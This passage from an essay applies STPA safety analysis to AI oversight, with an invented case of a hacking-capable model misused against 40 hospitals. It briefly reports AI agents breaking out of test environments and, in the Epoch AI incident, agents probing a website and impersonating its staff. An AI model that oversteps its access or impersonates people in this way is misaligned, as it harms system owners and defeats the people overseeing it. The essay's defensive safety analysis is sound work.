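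A company that expects to be liable for an accident has a reason to look for problems, but it may still lack access to the records that would reveal them. An analyst can use the cost test to choose between two actors who could both carry out a duty, but the test is a poor reason to assign the duty to an actor who can't.

### Looking for causes without looking for culprits

Leveson would object to using a control structure to decide who is at fault. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she calls blame "the enemy of safety". Investigators who want a culprit tend to stop at the person closest to the accident, and people who fear punishment hide what they know. She wants investigators to ask why each person's actions made sense to that person at the time.

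The Irregular cases give her some support. Anthropic found the problem by reviewing its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and it published what it found. It described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", in which it would plan repairs as if it alone were responsible. Its discovery led to a warning to OpenAI within days. If regulators or the public had punished only the first company to come forward, the next one would have had a reason not to review its own tests.

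Readers infer blame from control structure diagrams, whatever the analyst intended. A contractor with six unsafe control actions looks worse than another party with two, even if the list is longer only because the analyst knew more about the contractor. Hindsight can add to the blame after an accident. If the analyst writes "the developer verifies network isolation" as a recommendation, a reader may assume that the developer had already agreed to do so and failed.

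An account that avoids blame can also become too vague to be useful. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer science professor, who objected that Irregular's account gave no dates, no named owners for the repairs and no way for outsiders to verify them. Leveson's approach doesn't require this vagueness, because it assigns every safety constraint to somebody. An analyst can name the person who must repair a problem without claiming that they caused it.

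The analyst can reduce the risk of misreading by marking each duty as existing or proposed and citing a source for each existing one. The analyst should also state in the same document which actors were examined closely. Companies whose systems the models entered may still want compensation, and a court would have to decide whether they are owed it, using evidence about law and conduct that STPA doesn't collect.

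### Whether a wide boundary lets everyone off

The more actors an analyst adds to the model, the more others each actor can blame. A wide model of the Irregular tests might include the engineers who configured the network, the developers who wanted quick results, the investors who funded the work and the governments that set no binding rules, all of whom may have influenced what happened. If the analysis concludes only that "the industry shares responsibility for secure testing", it gives nobody a task. The signal at the steel plant stayed broken for the same reason.

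Published guidance can leave the same problem unsolved. On October 16, three US agencies issued ten practices for organizations that train or test AI agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* says these include designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. The advice is sensible but voluntary, so it doesn't give any particular company a duty until a law or contract adopts it. The problem also extends beyond Irregular. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October in which agents probed Epoch's site and impersonated its staff during an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs.

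Courts have ways to compensate a victim when many parties contributed to the harm. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, which can then seek shares from the others. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, notes that the many-hands problem has also led to arguments for strict liability, under which a victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. These rules help determine who pays, but not who should check the network.

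The analyst can keep the system boundary wide and still assign each constraint to a specific person. For example, "The companies jointly ensure isolation" could become two jobs. Irregular's engineer closes the network, and the developer's engineer tries to reach a harmless outside address from inside the test. A named manager at the developer then withholds the model until both results are in writing. If the check fails or nobody does it, the manager has the duty, authority, feedback and time to prevent the test from starting.

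Some constraints have no single person with the authority to enforce them. If two rival governments would both have to act, naming an official in one of them would create a crumple zone, because that official can't command the other government. The analyst should leave the gap visible in the model until the governments agree on who will act.

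## One scenario under five boundaries, and a procedure for choosing

An analyst can see how much the system boundary matters by examining the same events several times, each time with more actors inside the boundary. In an invented case, a developer uses two cloud companies to sell access to an AI model with strong hacking abilities. Cloud A alerts the developer to suspicious use within an hour, while Cloud B sends a report once a month.

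- January 10: The developer releases the model. A software company gets it through Cloud B and builds it into a tool that checks hospital networks for weaknesses.
- March 3: An extortionist subscribes to the tool, pretending to work for a group of hospitals. By March 5, the tool has found the same flaw in the remote-access software of 40 hospitals. The software company doesn't tell the people who maintain that software.
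- April 1: Cloud B's monthly report reaches the developer, which has the extortionist's account closed two days later.
- May 10: A foreign lab publishes the weights of a comparable model. The extortionist downloads it and uses it to write the attack.
- May 20: The maintainers publish a patch, two weeks after an independent researcher told them about the flaw.
- June 8: The extortionist attacks all 40 hospitals. Twelve have installed the patch. The other 28 lose their networks for three days.

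The loss stays fixed under every boundary: patients come to harm because hospital networks fail.

### What each boundary adds

Each row keeps the actors from the rows above it and adds more:

| Boundary | Hazard the analyst can now state | New unsafe control action | Who appears responsible | What remains invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer only | The model helps people break into hospital networks despite the developer's safeguards. | The developer releases the model through Cloud B without requiring prompt alerts. | The developer | Why Cloud B reports only once a month |
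| Plus chip and cloud suppliers | A cloud keeps running the model for a customer after signs of abuse. | Cloud B keeps serving the suspicious requests in March. | Cloud B | Who sent the requests, since Cloud B's customer is the software company |
| Plus deployers and users | The tool examines hospital networks for people who don't have the hospitals' permission. | The software company approves a subscriber without asking the hospitals. | The software company and the extortionist | Where the extortionist got help after April 3 |
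| Plus foreign developers | A banned user can switch to an equally capable model. | The foreign lab publishes the weights without testing what the model can do once someone removes its safeguards. | The foreign lab | Why 28 hospitals still had the flaw in June |
| Plus hospital and software defenders | Hospitals run remote-access software that attackers can exploit. | A hospital leaves the patch uninstalled for 19 days. | Hospital technicians | Why hospitals have so few technicians, which depends on whoever funds them |

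The events are the same in every row, but the apparent culprit changes each time. The fourth column gives the impression a hurried reader might form, which can be unfair. For example, if managers refused to let the technicians take systems offline to install the patch, the technicians had a duty they lacked the means to carry out, which makes them a potential crumple zone.

Each boundary leads to a real remedy, but none of the remedies is sufficient. If Cloud B had sent alerts as quickly as Cloud A, the developer could have closed the account on March 3, before the tool finished its search. The extortionist could then have waited until May and done the search with the foreign lab's model.

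The widest boundary also lets the analyst examine the report that the software company never sent to the maintainers. Suppose it had reported the flaw on March 5 and the maintainers had again needed two weeks. The patch would have come out on March 19, giving hospitals 81 days to install it instead of 19. In the actual 19 days, 70 percent of the hospitals failed to do so. If hospitals had continued to install the patch at the same rate, the number still exposed on June 8 would have been:

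40 × 0.7^(81/19) ≈ 9

About 9 hospitals would have lost their networks instead of 28. The estimate may be optimistic, because attackers study patches to find the flaws they fix, so an earlier patch might have led to an earlier attack. Still, the report would have cost the software company very little.

### What a wide boundary costs

The number of possible links between actors grows much faster than the number of actors. Each of n actors could send commands or information to n − 1 others, so the number of possible one-way links is:

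n × (n − 1)

The developer, the two clouds and a chip seller make 4 actors, with up to 12 links between them. The widest boundary might add the software company, its users, the foreign lab, the lab's government, the maintainers, the hospitals, a hospital regulator and a national cybersecurity agency. That would triple the number of actors to 12 and multiply the maximum number of links by eleven, to 132.

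Most models need far fewer links. A drawing of this scenario might have about 30, because the chip seller has no dealings with the hospitals and the foreign lab doesn't answer to their regulator. But the analyst should at least briefly check the pairs with no link, since the software company and the maintainers were one such pair. Spending two minutes on each of the 132 possible links would take 4.4 hours, while studying the commands, feedback and delays on every one could take months.

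Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with groups, such as one "flight crew" for two or three pilots, and "zooming in" later. Grouping works for actors with similar authority, feedback and speed. Drawing the two clouds as one box would hide that only Cloud B was slow.

### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure combines STPA with advice from other kinds of system modeling:

1. Fix the losses to prevent and the decision that the model should inform.
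2. List the roles that could affect those losses, before attaching company names to them.
3. Grade each role's control by authority, feedback and speed, and place the roles with useful control inside the boundary.
4. Write an interface assumption for everyone left outside, with an owner and a sign that it has failed.
5. Move each doubtful actor across the boundary and record what changes.
6. Stop when further moves change no decision.

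The procedure is a synthesis, and nobody has validated it in trials. A trial would be feasible, since researchers have compared safety analysis techniques experimentally, for example in *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016). There is less evidence on boundaries. *The effects of using system dynamics-based decision support models* describes an experiment on which issues and stakeholders 40 policy-makers included in a decision. The experiment used system dynamics, a method of simulating how quantities build up and affect one another. The paper notes that few studies had measured how such modeling affects people's decisions.

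The decision comes first because an analyst modeling "AI oversight" in general has no reason to leave anything out. *Closing the Loop*, a textbook chapter on system dynamics, explains that without a particular problem modelers would have "no rational basis for drawing a boundary". If the developer must decide whether to release its next model through both clouds, and on what conditions, the difference between Cloud A and Cloud B is essential. A health ministry deciding how much to spend on hospital technicians is concerned with the same loss but could treat both clouds as part of the environment. *A modeler's guide to studying the resilience of social-technical-environmental systems* (2020) notes that boundaries often need to change when the research interest does.

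In the grading step, the analyst should record what an actor can tell others as well as what it can do. Rismani and colleagues note that a construction company can put safety fences only around the roof it is repairing. Its workers could still warn the neighbor about an unsafe roof, and the developer could likewise warn hospitals whose software it can't patch.

### Writing interface assumptions that somebody checks

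Aviation offers examples of useful interface assumptions. Leveson and Thomas document those behind TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry. TCAS can't show pilots an aircraft without a working transponder, a device that transmits information about the aircraft, so its safety depends on every aircraft having one. Its designers also assumed that traffic might reach 24 aircraft within five nautical miles by 1990 and would get no denser for the next 20 years. Because that assumption covered a fixed period, later engineers knew when to review it.

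The handbook calls for recording each such assumption, along with how and when to check it and what to do if it fails. Someone also has to be responsible for the check. Before the 2002 collision over southern Germany, everyone was supposed to be able to rely on the airline to train its pilots to obey TCAS when it conflicted with air traffic control. The airline had not done so for a long time, and apparently either nobody was responsible for finding out or whoever was responsible wasn't checking. The air traffic control center was also supposed to have two controllers on duty, but for some time it had left one to work alone at night.

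If the developer leaves Cloud B outside its model, the interface assumption might read:

> Cloud B alerts the developer within an hour of suspicious use. The developer's head of monitoring is responsible for this assumption and every Monday sends a harmless test request through Cloud B that should trigger an alert. If no alert arrives within an hour, the developer accepts no new customers through Cloud B until the alerts work.

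In the scenario, this test would have failed on the first Monday, almost two months before the extortionist subscribed.

The developer might also assume that no comparable open model will appear for four months. A threat analyst could be responsible for this assumption. A credible report that a foreign lab is already testing such a model would suggest that the assumption is failing, and the developer would then warn hospitals that they have less time for repairs. Because the developer can't make the foreign lab wait, it should use the assumption to set a deadline, not to justify weaker safeguards.

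Both assumptions are more favorable than the worst case that STPA normally requires analysts to assume for the environment. An analyst who can't find anyone to take responsibility for a favorable assumption should delete it and plan for the worst plausible behavior. For Cloud B, that would mean planning for no alerts.

### Moving actors across the boundary

When it is unclear whether an actor belongs inside the boundary, the analyst moves the actor across it while keeping the loss and the decision to be made the same. The analyst then records which hazards appear or disappear and whether the move would lead to a different choice.

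For the developer's release decision, moving Cloud B inside the boundary adds the condition that Cloud B must send alerts within an hour. Moving the software company inside adds the condition that its tool may examine a network only after the owner agrees. With the foreign lab inside, the developer learns that its own restrictions may protect hospitals for only four months, which gives it a reason to help hospitals repair their software before release. Moving the chip seller inside adds the hazard that chips could reach a front company, but this doesn't affect the release decision because the extortionist needed only a few machines. The chip seller can therefore stay outside for this decision, although an official who grants export licenses would have to include it.

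Moving actors one at a time can miss a problem that involves two of them. If the software company is inside and the maintainers are outside, the model contains nobody to receive a report about the flaw. If only the maintainers are inside, it contains nobody to send one. The analyst may conclude that neither move matters and stop too soon. With 11 actors besides the developer, there are 55 pairs to try and 2,048 possible combinations:

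11 × 10 ÷ 2 = 55

2¹¹ = 2,048

Nobody will try them all, so a sensible compromise is to move two actors together when one knows something the other could act on.

The stopping rule also depends on which options the analyst considers. If the developer can only release the model or withhold it, many moves will appear to change nothing. If it can also delay release on one cloud, share flaws with maintainers or restrict some customers, more actors become relevant. The analyst should therefore list the options before the first move and include some that require other people's cooperation.

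There is some evidence that checking boundaries is worth the time. In *Levels of Confidence in System Dynamics Modeling*, Zagonel and Corbet describe an earlier comparison of tests for simulation models. Sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's numbers to see how the results respond, gave relatively little benefit for the effort it took compared with tests such as whether the boundary was adequate. The researchers who ran the comparison acknowledged that their measures were somewhat subjective and that the results could vary considerably between models. Zagonel and Corbet also feared that ranking tests this way would lead people to check off as many tests as possible with as little effort as possible. An analyst could similarly misuse the moving test by trying only actors that obviously don't matter.

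### Putting a developer's model inside a national one

The developer and the national cybersecurity agency need different levels of detail, so each can have its own model, with one nested inside the other. Control structures can be nested to match the real relationships between systems, as *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) explains. The agency's model shows the developer as a single box with a few arrows, and the developer's own model shows the people and software inside that box.

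Nesting also saves work. Suppose the national model has 12 actors and the developer's own model has 15 controllers. Putting everyone in one model would replace the developer's box with 15 new ones, for a total of 26:

26 × 25 = 650 possible links

Two nested models have:

(12 × 11) + (15 × 14) = 342 possible links

The saving is safe only if the two models agree about everything that crosses the developer's boundary. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts requests from outside bodies that scrutinize a developer as control actions. If the agency asks the developer for its records of an attack, the agency's model should therefore show the request as a command it gives, and the developer's model should show it as a command it receives and name the person who must answer it.

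Disagreements between the models can be hard to spot. The agency might assume in its model that the developer reports an attack within 24 hours of detecting it, while the developer's model counts the 24 hours from the end of its investigation. An investigation could take two weeks, so both organizations could believe that the reporting works until the agency needs a warning. *Convergent Anthropocene Systems-of-Systems* (2025) criticizes system dynamics diagrams for a related fault. They typically don't show the boundary or the inputs and outputs between linked systems, so readers may be unable to tell which parts belong to which system. For nested models of AI oversight, the agency and the developer could keep one shared list of everything that passes between them and use its definitions and deadlines in both models.

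The losses need to match too. Carlucci and colleagues left deaths outside the company off the developer's list of losses. With nested models, the agency can put those deaths on the national list and pass down a safety constraint, for example that the developer must warn hospitals when it finds someone mapping their networks. The developer then has a duty to protect patients even if its list includes only its own losses.

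### Convenient boundaries

No procedure can remove judgment from the choice of a boundary, so an analyst who wants to protect a client can follow all six steps and still arrive at a boundary that suits the client. The developer, for example, could define the decision as "which filter should we use?", list two filters as the options, and find that moving the clouds, the software company or the hospitals across the boundary changes nothing. Its records would still look thorough. *Boundary matters*, a paper on system dynamics and sustainability, points out that modelers, the people who commission them and stakeholders all make boundary judgments, and that people can use the method poorly or even unethically.

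Outside review helps because someone with different interests can question the choice of decision as well as the list of actors. De Troya and colleagues conclude from their work on the Dutch welfare program that mapping a system is inherently political, and they ask who has a say in what gets documented. A review can also be short. In their three-hour workshop sessions, participants worked alone for 40 minutes to mark up the researchers' map, then spent another 40 comparing their additions. A hospital technician, a software maintainer and a patient representative could do the same with the developer's map. Working alone first makes it less likely that the most confident person will decide what everyone else notices.

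The reviewers should also be able to require the developer to move one actor of their choice across the boundary, and see the result. But if the developer picks all the reviewers, it may pick friendly ones. Reviewers may also need confidential facts, such as how long the developer takes to act on an alert. Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures and giving the full operational data to a designated auditor in confidence. The auditor could then check the developer's claims about speed without revealing the developer's weak points to attackers, though the public would have to trust the auditor.

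### Stale assumptions

An interface assumption can be true when the analyst writes it and false a few months later. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that determined in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert. The catalyst's composition and manufacture later changed, and it was involved in two explosions at the company's plants. Despite the explosions, engineers designing a new plant still assumed the catalyst was inert, and that plant later had a serious accident involving it.

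People often explain away a warning that conflicts with their other goals, which psychologists call defensive avoidance. For this reason, Leveson and Thomas advise organizations to decide on the response before an assumption fails, and suggest that an independent group may need to do the monitoring instead of the project's managers. A developer's sales team should not judge whether Cloud B's alerts are good enough.

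Scheduled revision catches gradual changes that no single event would reveal. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a developer's controls could weaken over weeks and months as staff grant exceptions to access rules, remove monitoring rules that haven't caught anything, and ask the same reviewers to check more code. Each change may be reasonable alone, so a reviewer needs to look at them together. Every assumption also needs a date and the AI model version it covers. Civil society staff who studied the Dutch welfare program couldn't tell from the public register whether its risk assessments still applied to the version in use.

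Scheduled reviews alone are too slow for AI. In the hospital scenario, quarterly reviews after the January 10 release would fall on April 10 and July 10. The foreign lab publishes its weights on May 10 and the attack comes on June 8, both between reviews. Leveson and Thomas recommend "signposts", events that trigger a check whenever they occur. These should include the release of a comparable open model and any change of the developer's own model. Carlucci and colleagues point out that when a company switches to a new model, its monitoring may still be set up for the old one, so a control that worked on Friday may be inadequate on Monday.

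Checking every assumption could overwhelm a small team. Leveson wrote the full TCAS specification, including its assumptions, in her spare time over a few months, but TCAS is one device, and the companies in an AI control structure change their products constantly. The developer can limit the work by checking assumptions more often when their failure would cause harm faster. It could test Cloud B's alerts weekly, because the extortionist's search took only two days, and review the chip seller's place in the model yearly.
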